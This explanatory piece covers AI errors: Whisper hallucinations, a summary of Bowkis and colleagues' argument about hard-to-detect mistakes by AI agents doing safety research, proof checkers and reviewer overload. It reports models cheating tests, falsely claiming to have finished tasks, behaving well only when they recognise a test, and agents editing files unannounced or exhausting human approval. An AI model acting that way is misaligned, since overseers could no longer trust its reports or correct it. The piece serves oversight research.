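An invented ten-word sentence in a 2,000-word transcript adds only half a percentage point to this rate, even if it changes what the speaker seems to have admitted or agreed to. For a recording without speech, the formula divides by zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore uses a simpler test for such recordings, counting any text as a hallucination.

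A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues drew attention to the problem in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection for the study of aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. A reviewer who replayed only the passages with unclear speech could miss a sentence that Whisper had inserted into a pause.

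Whisper's standard software has a filter that discards a passage only if the model puts the chance of no speech above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1.0. The filter therefore keeps text to which the model assigned a high probability, even when the chance of no speech is also high. Confidence scores fail in much the same way on fluent mistranslations.

With those thresholds, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports high hallucination rates on recordings without speech. On city sounds, the rate was 95% for the large version of Whisper and 67% for the small one. On another collection, it was 75% for the large version and 82% for the small one. Barański and colleagues had earlier measured a rate of 40.3% for the large version. The rate depends on the recordings, and the larger model does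 not always hallucinate less.

Later systems seem better but still invent text. In tests on noise, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports rates of invented text of 25.2% for Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3% for FunASR. The paper's own model, which is trained to recognise when a signal is too uncertain to transcribe, had a rate of 4.5%. Its developers chose the test recordings, and the result does not show how often the model invents words during pauses in real conversations. A system that outputs nothing more often could also miss quiet speech, so a buyer should test for both errors.

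A person can easily detect an invented sentence by replaying the recording at the right point, if someone has kept the recording. The language models that check clinical notes against transcripts would not help, because they would treat the invented sentence in the transcript as part of the consultation.

### "Alien mistakes" in AI safety research

AI developers may soon rely on AI agents for much of the research into whether more advanced systems are safe. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The assessment they consider is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

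Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers cannot safely release a powerful system just to see whether it causes serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge what it implies. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear criteria for success "fuzzy". They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because agents trained on those judgements would learn the same errors, and human reviewers would then approve them.

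Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find. The evidence for these reasons varies a good deal.

| Reason | How it would hide errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alien mistakes | Agents work differently from people, so they make errors reviewers do not expect | A hypothetical example, plus research on models recognising authorship |
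| Training on approval | Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest | Reasoning about how training works |
| Correlated research | Agents with the same training repeat one another's errors | Supported by studies of shared errors in other tasks |
| Volume | Reviewers have too much to read and check less carefully | Research on automation bias in other work |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | Nobody can follow the reasoning well enough to find the error | Speculation about future systems |

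A test file named scheming_test.py, the alien mistake mentioned earlier, could lead a system to behave well only because it recognises the test. Bowkis and colleagues add that a test written by an AI agent might be recognisable from its style, since models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from slight clues. A reviewer would probably not think to check for this, but could do so by showing the material to a separate copy of the system and asking whether it looks like a test.

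Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often agents make alien mistakes or how often reviewers miss them. The figures they cite are for serious faults that people also have. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

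The argument about correlated research holds even if the mistakes are ordinary ones. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the papers all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and are all wrong whenever it is false, that chance is 20%. Human researchers can share false assumptions too, but copies of one model may share many more.

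In other sciences, later work corrects many errors, but in AI safety research an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. An undetected error there could therefore do much more harm than one in a translation, even if it is no more likely.

No check has yet solved the problem. One approach is to train agents on tasks that people can judge, in the hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. Another is to split a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues consider both unproven, partly because some of the smaller judgements would still be fuzzy. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team looks for them. This planted-error test for AI safety research could provide some of the missing detection rates.

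### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a check can work equally well on human errors and on errors unlike those humans make. Language models have produced false proofs that are convincing enough that a human reader might accept them. A proof checker such as Lean is much less likely to accept them. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the permitted rules, the axioms and results already proved. The kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

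Unless the kernel has a bug, it will detect every invalid step, whether or not the argument sounds plausible or resembles anything a mathematician would write. Reviewers therefore don't need to know what mistakes the author tends to make.

Reviewers still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what the author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Someone who overlooks this rule could correctly prove a different statement from the one they had in mind. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is also easy to prove, but useless. Reviewers must also check that the proof contains no extra axioms or placeholders for missing steps. All this is usually much less work than checking a long proof line by line.

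Looking up a court case has a similar advantage, since an invented case will not appear in the records, however convincing its name. The lookup is less reliable than a proof checker because the records can be incomplete. Translation has no equivalent of the kernel because there is no complete set of formal rules for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### Familiar errors and overloaded reviewers

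Many errors that escape review are familiar human errors. Lawyers misread precedents, and scientists cite papers for claims those papers do not make. Reviewers miss these errors because finding them requires reading the cited source, whether a person or an AI system made the mistake. Reviewers would still have to do that reading if AI systems made errors more like people's.

Oversight can also fail when the reviewer has too much to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes agents that repeatedly ask users to approve their next step until the users stop paying close attention. The agents also produce plans, messages and results faster than people can read them. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Deleting the wrong file is an ordinary mistake, but a user who approves requests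 without reading them closely will probably not prevent it.

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. The paper draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get less practice as automation improves, which leaves them poorly prepared to take over when they are most needed. It recommends building pauses into the agent's work, rotating reviewers and making sure they keep practising the task. These recommendations are sensible, but this is a position paper and does not test them.

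Some overseers cannot intervene in time even if they recognise a mistake. An agent may edit or delete files without telling the user, or change its plan without a usable explanation. These overseers need better access and the authority to stop the agent, rather than a better description of its errors.

To help separate these causes, an auditor could plant the same errors in work given to two similar groups of reviewers, one with the usual deadline and one with twice as long. If the group with more time catches many more errors, the workload is a large part of the problem. If it catches no more, the reviewers probably need access to the source, more subject knowledge or a different check.
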